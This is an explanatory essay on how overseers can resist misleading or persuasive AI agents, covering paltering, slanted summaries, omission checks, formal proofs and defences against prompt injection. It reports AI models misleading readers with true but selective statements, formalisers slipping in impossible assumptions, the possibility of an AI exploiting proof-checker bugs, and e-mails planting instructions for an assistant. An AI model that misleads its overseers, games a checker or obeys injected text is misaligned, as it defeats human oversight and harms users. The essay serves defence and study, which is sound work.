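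The experiment was small, and one of its co-authors, Francesca Gino, later faced a research-misconduct investigation over other papers. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected this paper's data, three of the other four authors say she did not help collect the data for this experiment, and the fourth doesn't know.

A fact-checker would have passed the buyer's answer, which was misleading but true. If the buyer could have answered only yes or no, misleading the seller would have required a lie, which a check might have caught. The engineer could likewise combine fact-checking with one-word answers, provided she thinks of the right question. If she asks her agent whether the load test covered the busiest hour and allows only yes or no, it must either admit the gap or make a false statement that the test log would expose.

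An AI may slant its account of the facts even if nobody tells it to mislead. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 versions of AI models 160 invented decisions, each with three facts in favour and three against. Each model wrote one neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as encouraging people to invest. The goal hardly changed which facts the models included, but it led them to put favourable facts earlier and to describe the favourable facts or the drawbacks in ways that helped the institution. For example, "just $8,900" states a maximum cost accurately but makes it sound small.

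The models kept the unfavourable facts, which is somewhat reassuring. But leaving one out of a list of six would be conspicuous, and an agent with months of payment data has far more to choose from. Giannouris and colleagues measured the summaries but not their effect on readers, so the slant may have done little harm.

Training can make paltering more damaging. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared an AI assistant before and after training on human feedback, and estimated how much each of four misleading techniques worsened users' decisions in a marketplace. After training, paltering became the most harmful of the four, and its estimated harm nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the paper's scale. A developer that used fact-checks to penalise only false statements would not penalise paltering, which misleads with true ones, and might even encourage it.

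Penalising paltering directly is difficult because people don't agree on what counts. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), raters labelled the statements that human and AI persuaders made when arguing for right and wrong answers. They agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other label. The persuaders still used outright falsehoods more often than misleading truths, so a fact-checking filter would have had many statements to remove. Persuaders could shift towards misleading truths if their statements were filtered this way.

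### True reports and unsupported rumours

If the engineer has a program read the thirty pages for her, true statements may mislead the program too. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested this with 1,090 rumours from six news events. For each rumour, they gave AI models a selection of accurate social media posts that hinted at the rumour without establishing it. They first asked the models to interpret the posts, then to judge whether the posts supported the rumour.

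Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 42.4%. One rumour was that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts placed him near the start of the attack and later reported his death. Neither fact shows who died first, but all five copies of one model accepted the rumour.

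The posts seem to have caused most of this. On a smaller set of 158 rumours, three small models accepted 57–89% after reading the posts, but only 6–20% when they relied on general knowledge alone. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than known to be false, so accepting one was not always a factual mistake, but the models were still wrong to treat the posts as conclusive.

Hu and colleagues tried two ways of catching these errors. A majority vote among five copies of the same model still accepted 60–75% of the rumours, depending on the model family. An AI reviewer that saw the posts and all five reports accepted 58–70%. The five copies had read the same posts and tended to make the same unsupported inference. Asking two of the models to reason step by step made them slightly more likely to accept a rumour.

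All the readers in this study were AI models, so it doesn't show how the engineer would react to the same posts. The human evidence for this weakness comes from the land sale and the conversations about conspiracy theories. Most of the models were also small or old by late-2026 standards. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, acceptance fell from 85.5% for the smallest to 65.9% for the largest, so stronger readers may do better.

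### Checking for direct support

Hu and colleagues also propose checking what the true statements establish. A program takes a conclusion and tests whether each post on its own would prove it if the post is accurate. For example, posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers make it plausible that an airport has closed, but none of them proves it, whereas a post quoting an accurate official closure notice would. If the posts together push toward a conclusion but none directly supports it, the program warns the reader without hiding any posts.

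They tested the check with four small models, which judged 158 rumours and 80 true claims. The warnings, together with a new option to answer "uncertain", raised the share of correct decisions by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. When they replaced the real names with invented ones and generated the posts again, the gains were 5.6 to 13.7 points. The models got the warnings and the extra option together, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

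The final accuracy is less impressive than the gains, ranging from 68.3% to 76.8% with invented names and lower for every model with real ones. Rumours made up two-thirds of the test, and "uncertain" counted as a correct response to a rumour, so a reader that never accepted anything would have scored 66%.

The check also misses a lot of sound support. It found a directly supporting post for only 38.8% of the true claims, compared with 6.3% of the rumours. At these rates, if four in five of her agent's claims were true and the engineer accepted only claims that passed, she would decide correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 80% if she accepted everything. The loss in practice might be smaller, because the researchers assembled the posts for the true claims in the same indirect way as those for the rumours, and an honest agent would have good reason to include its most direct evidence.

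Some conclusions depend on several pieces of evidence combined. Hu and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's rapid descent, which takes two altitude readings from different times to establish. The check examines each reading separately, so it finds no direct support for the conclusion. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the check to follow such chains of reasoning, which would require the program to verify every step.

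Someone also has to state the conclusion before the program can test it. The engineer could list the claims the plan depends on, such as "the new service can handle our busiest hour". The program would find nothing on page 9 that establishes this claim and flag a gap that a fact-checker would miss. It might also flag the claim that the March update caused the double charges, since that depends on comparing the update's date with months of transactions. Deleting every flagged claim would remove a good lead along with a bad one, but if the program only marked them, she could spend her afternoon looking up the test hours and the transactions.

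## Replacing the argument with a summary

With a fact-checking program, the engineer still reads most of the agent's own sentences. She could instead have a reader she trusts, such as a colleague or an AI model too weak to be very persuasive, go through the thirty pages and write a neutral one-page summary. A forum post, *Some ideas on how to handle mildly superpersuasive*, proposes having a weaker model rephrase what the most capable models write, perhaps only at first or when there are signs of manipulation. It also suggests paraphrasing the messages people send to those models, which would make it harder for the models to adapt their text to a particular reader.

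### Whom the engineer has to trust

Suppose page 22 reports the nightly double charges in the middle of a passage about a company that betrays its most loyal customers while they sleep. A summariser could process the page in four steps.

| Step | Result for page 22 | What the engineer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the claims | "The old service has made a few double charges every night since the March update" | That the summariser understood the page and missed no claim |
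| Drop the rhetoric | The passage about loyal customers disappears | That the summariser can tell pressure from a reason |
| Attach the evidence | Each transaction number links to the company's own record | The people and systems that keep the records |
| State what it left out | "Omitted: a comparison with faults at two other companies" | That the summariser knows which omissions would matter to her |

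The first step exposes the summariser to the whole argument, so the agent may persuade the summariser instead of the engineer. The second step helps only if the persuasion comes from the wording, but the trusted adviser imagined in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* might use hardly any rhetoric.

The third step needs the least trust in the summariser, because the engineer can open a payment record herself. But the summariser must take the records from the company's systems, since copies in the agent's report could be incomplete or invented. The fourth step lists only what the summariser left out, so it won't reveal that the agent's load test skipped the busiest hour if the agent never mentioned it. True statements can therefore still mislead her after all four steps.

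### What a summary can lose

A summariser who works only from the thirty pages can't tell the engineer anything about them that they don't already contain. Information theorists call the general result the data-processing inequality:

I(plan; summary) ≤ I(plan; document)

Here the quantity I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose 100 plans each describe a load test. In 50 of them the test covered the whole day, and 45 of those plans are sound. In the other 50 it skipped the busiest hour, and only 20 of those are sound. An engineer who reads the originals can approve the first group, reject the second, and be right 75 times. If the summaries for both groups contain only "passed its load test", she can't tell the groups apart however carefully she reads, and the best she can do is approve all 100 and be right 65 times.

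A summariser who looks up the payment records can add information, but it comes from the records. The inequality also applies to what is on the page, and a tired reader may take in only part of that. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) cites research in which people remembered and learned more from summaries than from full texts. The engineer might well get more from one page she reads closely than from thirty she skims.

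The summariser still has to recognise which facts are decisive, and that can require understanding the argument as well as the agent does. On page 22, the important words may be "since the March update", because they suggest that the company could stop the double charges by undoing the update instead of replacing the service. A summariser who misses this might shorten the sentence to "the old service makes double charges every night", which is accurate but makes the case for replacement look stronger.

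Hospitals face a similar difficulty when AI summarises patients' records. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that separately assesses whether a sentence from the record belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. For the first assessment, it learns from clinicians' past summaries to estimate how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence. That suits hospital stays, which resemble one another. But a plan to replace one company's payment service has few precedents, and the system would give a low score to the kind of fact that earlier summarisers usually skipped, even if it were decisive this time.

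AI models also disagree about which details are important unless someone defines importance for them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading models grade how much the same medical details mattered. The models' agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 for a different pair of models that used written criteria on a larger set. The engineer's company could also write criteria, asking for every date an error rate changed and every condition a test didn't cover, but these would help only with the kinds of facts that someone thought to include.

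### Putting numbers on the trade

The earlier example of the encryption warnings shows how much a summary has to keep. There, 30% of the warnings were true, the full argument convinced the engineer of 95% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones, and acting on a warning scored +1 or −1. Now she reads only summaries. Let k be the share of decisive reasons that survive and r the share of manipulative force that survives. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that true warnings convince her k times as often as before and false ones r times as often. If she acts whenever she is convinced, her average score is

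0.30 × 0.95 × k − 0.70 × 0.90 × r = 0.285k − 0.63r

| What she reads | k | r | Average score per warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full argument | 1 | 1 | −0.35 |
| A good summary | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.10 |
| A summary that loses too many reasons | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| A summary that halves everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading summaries beats reading nothing only if r is less than about 45% of k. A summary that weakens good and bad arguments equally reduces her losses but can't produce a gain. If acting on a false warning did ten times as much harm, r would have to be below about 4.5% of k, which would be hard for any summariser to achieve.

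The same summariser can be useless when most proposals are good. In the earlier example with four in five plans sound, the engineer scored 0.57 per plan by approving the 95% that convinced her and 0.60 by approving everything unread. With the good summary from the table, she still scores 0.57. She avoids most of the bad plans, but she also turns down about a quarter of the sound ones because the summaries left out the reasons that would have convinced her. In this example, summaries with an r of 0.2 are worth reading only if k is at least 0.84.

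### How many decisive reasons survive

Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, measured something close to k. They broke the important arguments in a document into single facts, then had an AI model check how many of those facts a summary stated correctly. Their main test used 1,049 legal opinions, in which the arguments are the issues, the court's reasons and its conclusions. Summaries by the best of the eight models tested kept about 72% of the facts and those by the two smallest about 54%, while human-written summaries kept 98%.

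The models did much better on 40 articles about computer graphics, where the best model kept about 80% and the human summaries kept only slightly more. One likely reason is that arguments made up 74% of the text in the articles but only about 8% in the legal opinions. The engineer's thirty pages could be more like the legal opinions, with one decisive passage among a lot of other material.

If k were 0.72, summaries of the encryption warnings would be worth reading if r was below about 0.33. If k were 0.54, the limit would be 0.24. All eight models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the best models of late 2026 would probably keep more. But the proposal calls for a weaker model because the engineer may not trust the strongest ones.

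*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared answers that AI models and experts drew from research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers, but they left out some information, and the larger models had more omissions than the smaller ones. The models also tended to omit the same information, so asking a second model for another summary may not recover what the first one omitted.

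A summary can also keep a claim but drop the words that limit it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity such as "75% of patients", turning a past-tense result into a present-tense fact, and turning a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a broad conclusion, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion rose to 80.

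For the three worst models, broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in the summaries than in the originals, depending on the prompt. The Claude models stayed much closer to their sources. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of full medical articles with expert-written summaries from a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries.

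This is a strict test, since readers may not be misled by every change of tense, and some of the broader conclusions may have been correct. The models also date from early 2025 or before, but newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so later models may still have the problem. When the randomness of a model's wording was set to its lowest level, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at a commonly used setting.

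A summary could mislead the engineer with a sentence such as "the new service handles the company's traffic". If page 9 of the original gave the hours of the load test, she might have noticed that the busiest hour was missing, but the summary would have left out those hours, which were her only clue.

An instruction to be neutral can also remove information. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), the share of essays that took no side on whether money buys happiness was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on AI than among people without it. When AI models edited essays on self-driving cars, they moved the conclusions toward supporting such cars. If the evidence on the double charges is one-sided, a summary that gives both sides equal weight is misleading and may make the engineer think the evidence is uncertain.

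### Finding what a summary left out

A company could have another model check each summary for omissions, but models have trouble detecting them. Fox's team tested this on notes of medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error, then had AI models score both notes in each pair against the transcript. Random scoring would give the flawed note the lower score half the time. The models gave it the lower score 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, depending on how the researchers set up the task, but only 50–63% of the time when the error was a missing fact.

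Fox and colleagues suggest that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to look at. They got better results by having it first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version caught only 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both failed when a fact was missing from its main place in the note but stated in full elsewhere.

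A summary by the engineer's colleague might also be incomplete. The team also checked 98 notes that clinicians had written as models of good practice. Every note had at least one important discrepancy with the transcript, and the average was seven to eleven per note, depending on the collection. But people may be better than AI at checking for omissions. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, physicians caught missing facts about as often as they caught other errors.

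If somebody can name the fact in advance, there is a more precise test. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change that fact in the source, for example from "nearly three quarters" of schools to "nearly two thirds". They leave the summary as it is and measure how probable a language model finds its wording under each version of the source:

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

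where ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's words. A summary that states the fact should become less probable when the source no longer supports it, so Δ should be large. A summary that omits the fact should hardly be affected.

On 80 pairs of summaries, the method correctly distinguished the summary that included the fact from the one that omitted it 76–83% of the time, depending on the model. The best ordinary text comparison scored 64%, and guessing would score 50%. But Δ also changes when someone rewords the source without changing its meaning. After the researchers corrected for this in a simpler version of the method, accuracy fell to 59–62%. Karkehabadi and colleagues leave the user to choose the facts, so the engineer could check for the date of the March update only if somebody had already realised it might matter.

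### How much manipulative force survives

The evidence on r is thinner. A direct test would show some people a manipulative text and others a neutral rewrite, then compare how far their views moved. The closest work on rewriting, *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026), measured accuracy instead. It used AI models to reduce persuasive passages to short factual statements. Two people checked 200 of these and agreed that 91.2% matched the original. That is encouraging for the first two steps of the summary, but nobody tested whether the statements persuaded readers less or omitted the best reason in the passage.

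Removing the emotional language may not much weaken an argument that persuades mainly through facts. In the experiments on policy described earlier, the number of checkable claims in a conversation was closely related to how much it changed people's views. *Just the facts* reports an experiment with 1,297 people in which an AI argued against conspiracy beliefs in eight different ways and remained effective in most of them. This persistence is welcome when the AI is debunking false beliefs, but it could also help an agent that selects facts to support a bad plan. Cutting thirty pages to one would reduce the number of claims, which might make the argument less persuasive but would also make the decisive claim more likely to be lost.

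A summariser can add a slant. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) studied one-sentence summaries that 27 AI systems wrote of BBC news articles. In one case, the human-written summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. An AI system wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal". Both could be accurate, but the second also suggests how readers should feel about the facts. The human writers used this kind of framing in 31% of summaries on health and science and about 53% of those on politics, and larger models such as GPT-4 often used it more. The study measured whether summaries contained such framing, so it can't show how often readers reached a worse conclusion.

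Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that AI summaries changed the tone of the original in 26% of cases, for instance from neutral to negative. Many of these changes may have been harmless or even useful. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), breaks down the changes for several models. The most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, which an overseer might want in a summary of a sales pitch.

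But larger changes can affect decisions. The same researchers asked 70 people to read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original. The researchers had picked examples in which the summary drastically changed the tone, so the 32-point gap is a poor guide to the effect of a typical summary. They tried 18 ways of reducing the distortions, including an instruction that began by telling the model it was an unbiased summariser. None worked in every situation, and some created other problems.

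Summarising can even strengthen the manipulation, in which case r exceeds 1. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews give fake reviews too much weight. The summaries pick out themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than genuine ones do. In another version of the paper, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, sellers who manipulated their reviews gained more in sales rank than their competitors after Amazon introduced the summaries. An agent could similarly repeat a weak claim in slightly different words throughout its thirty pages, so that the summariser treats it as a main finding.

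Scepticism about summaries may not protect the engineer from any of this. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) generally preferred user reviews to AI summaries, and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. Some were influenced by a summary they had marked as unhelpful.

### Recognising persuasive wording

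Dropping the rhetoric would be easier if a program could find it first. Fact-checkers already have such a tool. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that looks for 23 persuasion techniques and highlights the sentences containing them. It is part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users.

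The classifier's accuracy is low. Its F1 score combines the share of real cases it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Across nine languages, it scored 41.8 out of 100 with all cases pooled and 23.7 when averaged over the techniques. A program could score 41.8 by finding about 42% of the real cases while about 58% of its alarms were false. A filter that deleted every sentence the classifier flagged would remove a lot of honest text and leave much of the rhetoric in place.

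Modern language models do better at the simpler task of judging whether a passage is persuasive at all, but they also have more trouble when the persuasion is subtle. Modzelewski and colleagues told AI models to rewrite persuasive passages to make the persuasion harder to detect without changing the meaning, and detection scores fell by about 20% on average. When the models wrote persuasive text freely, it was easier to detect than human persuasion, probably because they overdid it. So a filter based on wording would work best on an agent that isn't trying to avoid it.

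Even a perfect detector of persuasive wording would not show which parts to delete, because good reasons are also persuasive. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 features of persuasive text, drawn from research in psychology and communication. These include propaganda and urgency, but also evidence, specific detail, clear logic and answers to opposing views. The paper's program treats numbers and words such as "because" as signs of persuasion, and the paper states that the program's scores don't show whether a claim is true.

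By that standard, the transaction numbers on page 22 are among the most persuasive parts of the document. A filter could target only the emotional features and leave the evidence alone, but it might then delete the statement that customers will lose more money tonight. That statement is urgent and alarming, and if the double charges are real, it is also a good reason to act today.

### Giving the recommendation without the case

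If a summary cuts enough of the argument, the engineer sees only the agent's recommendation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding an explanation helps. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Everyone except a control group also read an explanation GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

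The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People who read the neutral version followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. The persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme version had a weaker one. Much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. About 30% of the people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those who read either of the persuasive versions, though this difference could be due to chance.

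The neutral style therefore gave people no obvious protection. An overseer who reads a calm summary of the agent's reasons might follow its recommendation more often without choosing any better. But participants already had the facts in the table, so the experiment tested explanations that could interpret those facts, not ones that added decisive new information. The engineer doesn't know about the double charges until somebody tells her. The explanations were also honest attempts to support the AI's real prediction, and an agent trying to mislead her might do more damage.

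### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared the decisions people make after reading an AI's full argument with those they make after reading a neutral summary of it. The product-review study comes closest, but the original texts were ordinary reviews, and a purchase has no correct answer.

A useful experiment would give experienced engineers a set of proposals that the researchers already knew to be sound or unsound, in roughly the proportions overseers see at work. An AI would argue for every proposal as persuasively as it could. One group would read the full argument and another a neutral summary, with the same time to decide and the same access to records. A third group would read only a plain description of the proposal and spend the rest of the time on their own research. Without the third group, the experiment could show that summaries are safer than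 full arguments, but not whether either is worth reading.

The researchers could then calculate k by dividing the summary group's approval rate for sound proposals by the full-argument group's rate. The same calculation for unsound proposals would give r. If people who read the full arguments approved 95% of the sound proposals, distinguishing a summariser with a k of 0.8 from one with a k of 0.6 would take about 93 independent judgments of sound proposals for each summariser.

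A fourth group should read a one-page version that the persuasive AI wrote itself. Without this group, the researchers couldn't tell whether a lower r came from the summariser or only from the shorter length. If length alone explained it, a company could get the same benefit from a word limit, without having to trust a summariser. The researchers should also repeat the test after letting the AI practise against the summariser, because an AI that knows how the summaries are made can write for the summariser instead of the overseer.

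## Letting software read instead

A summariser, human or AI, can be persuaded by the argument it is supposed to condense. Software that only tests whether a text follows fixed rules avoids this problem, because its result doesn't depend on how convincing the text sounds. Proof checkers work this way when they test whether a mathematical proof is valid. One design for AI assistants also depends on such software, and keeps the text of e-mails and web pages away from the model that chooses the assistant's actions.

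### Proofs that nobody reads

A proof checker needs a statement and a proof in a formal language. Each step of the proof must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier steps by one of a small set of rules, and the program rejects the whole proof if any step fails. Comments in the file and any article that comes with it don't affect the result, so an overseer can ignore the AI's prose.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, written with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics. He published no conventional paper, only code for a proof checker called Lean (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The code has 17.4 million lines, which would take about 200 days to read at one line a second without a break. But several checkers had accepted the proof within a day, according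 to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

*Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (Novaknown, 2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, as saying that nobody understands the proof but that he trusts it more than any other he has encountered. He could hardly say the same of a 17-million-line argument in English. Extra length can make an ordinary argument more persuasive, but in a formal proof it only adds computing time, because the software still checks every line.

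The same method works on software. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse (Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026)). The project started from existing "fuzz tests", programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. Unlike a fuzz test, a proof can cover every possible input.

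Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 MB, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports. The proofs total about 180 million lines for Rocq, a checker similar to Lean, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

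### What people still have to read

A checked proof establishes only its exact statement. Suppose the engineer's agent proves that the new payment service never crashes. A service that charged every customer twice could pass the same check, so the guarantee would be true but irrelevant to her problem.

The mismatch can be much harder to see. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the standard theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set has a highest value. A correct formal version is "there is a point x such that, for every point y, f(y) ≤ f(x)". Swapping the first two phrases gives "for every point y, there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)". This second version is true of every function, even one with no highest value, because x can be y. Lean will accept a proof of either version, and a hurried reader could easily mistake one for the other.

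An AI can also turn a false claim into a true theorem by adding an impossible assumption. *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent correction". In one of its examples, which *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes, the researchers gave an AI translator the faulty step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the right answer is 45. The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. All the specially trained translators in the FaithformBench study made such errors, and those that were best at translating correct statements made the most.

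Even an assumption that could be true can undermine a guarantee. The agent might prove that the new service never charges anyone twice, provided that no payment request arrives twice. The engineer would have to notice that repeated requests are one of the things she is worried about.

Errors like these are common. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, cite a study in which an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well-formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning, so about a third of the accepted statements were wrong. OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean files. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 such files did not state the theorem their paper claimed. A second AI can look for these mismatches, but AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty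 specifications in another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite.

The Riemann proof was safer in this respect because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it before Claude proved anything. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before the proof, set out the tests that an AI-written Lean proof should pass. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that people had vetted the statement, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that the proof was valid. For the third test, they put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with what Alpöge's code proved.

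A company can likewise settle the statement to be proved before the AI starts work. Google's *AlphaProof Code* did this for Signal, the encrypted messaging system. An agent guided by people wrote the specifications, and AlphaProof Code then accepted only proofs that matched the approved version. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report 6.5 million lines of proof that depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description.

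| Project | Proof, in lines | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17.4 million | Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis |
| 123 libraries | About 180 million | The test programs, and a model of the processor and of Linux |
| Signal | 6.5 million | About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description |

For Signal, that leaves one line to trust for every 250 lines of proof. At 50 lines a page, 26,000 lines would still fill 520 pages, compared with the agent's thirty. Other projects could reuse the description of the processor, though.

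Both software projects worked on compiled code, the instructions a processor carries out. This avoids another common error, in which an AI first writes its own simplified model of a program and its proofs apply only to that model. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model a database's method for keeping its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the textbook version of the method, and its model passed every check but had little to do with the actual database.

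### Who checks the checker

The checker could also be wrong. Lean relies on a small program, the *kernel*, to approve each proof. In August 2026, Lean's developers published reports on kernel bugs that could have let false proofs through. Powerful AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He has not seen an AI agent try this without someone asking it to.

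Lean's developers responded partly by encouraging people to write more checkers, since independently written programs are unlikely to share a bug. They also added con-leche, a checker proven never to accept a contradiction, provided standard set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), that proof doesn't rule out bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so the developers made a version in a second programming language.

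Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, so the same family of models wrote both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. This matters little here, because checkers written by other people also accepted the proof, but an overseer shouldn't rely only on a checker that her agent wrote. The volunteers also ran their checks on an exported copy of the proof that couldn't execute any code. Even software that can't be persuaded may need this kind of protection from untrusted text.

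The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objects to the whole approach. It says that nobody can claim to understand such a proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can be fully certain the proof is correct. The last point is weak, since few long proofs by people have had as many independent checks. But the loss of understanding matters to an overseer too. If the engineer had only a proof that the old service can charge customers twice, she wouldn't know that undoing the March update might fix the fault. She would have to read an explanation or investigate the fault herself.

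### An assistant that never sees the e-mail

AI assistants have a related problem with instructions hidden in the text they read. If an e-mail tells the assistant to delete the user's messages, the assistant may treat this as an order from the user. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a defence that uses two language models and an ordinary program called the controller.

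Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in his latest e-mail.

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It lists the steps: fetch the e-mail, find the name of the document, fetch the document and send it to Bob.
2. The controller fetches the e-mail and stores it under a label, $VAR1.
3. The reading model reads the e-mail and returns the name of a document. It has no access to any tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
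4. The controller checks that the reply has the form of a file name and stores it as $VAR2. The planning model learns only that the step is finished.
5. The controller fetches the file named in $VAR2 and sends it to Bob's address from the user's contacts.

The planning model, which makes the decisions, never receives the text of the e-mail. Willison allows one exception, when the reading model has to choose from fixed categories such as "invoice" or "complaint". The controller can then confirm that the reply is one of those categories and pass it to the planning model. This resembles the oracle that may only pick from a list of answers.

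The e-mail can't change the steps of the plan, but it can still affect the values the plan uses. For example, it could supply the file name of a payroll spreadsheet that Bob has no right to see. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, introduces a system called CaMeL to address this weakness. As Willison explains, CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program and checks the inputs and outputs of each step, so that data goes only where it is allowed.

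CaMeL does this by labelling each value with its origin and applying the company's rules whenever the assistant is about to act. A rule might forbid sending Bob any file he can't already open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this as more robust than searching text for suspicious phrases, because it doesn't depend on recognising a particular trick. The paper also warns that CaMeL's programs use a form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to guarantee where information will end up, and suggests a simpler language designed for security.

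### What the separation costs

A planning model can't respond to something it hasn't seen. If Bob wrote "send the March report, or February's if March isn't final", a plan to fetch one named document would have no step to check whether March is final. The planner could allow for some of these cases in advance, but not for a request that nobody expected.

The number of tasks lost therefore depends on how many require the assistant to change its plan after reading. In a made-up example, an unprotected assistant completes 850 of 1,000 tasks, and 200 of those require a change of plan. A strict separation would reduce the total to 650. If hidden instructions would otherwise have caused harm in one task in 1,000, the company would lose 200 completed tasks to prevent one incident. That could be worthwhile for an assistant that can transfer money, but probably not for one that sorts newsletters.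 *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) takes a similar view of the trade-off, examining ten kinds of assistant to find restrictions that give each one meaningful protection without making it much less useful.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The alternative is to let the assistant read everything and have the user approve each risky action, but he expected people to get tired and click "OK" every time. He may have been right, since users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of its requests to run a command.

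The separation also protects only the planning model. If the user asks for a summary of an e-mail, the controller displays the reading model's text, and the user reads any persuasion it contains. Willison warns that such text could still trick people into giving away their data.

### Questions without a checkable answer

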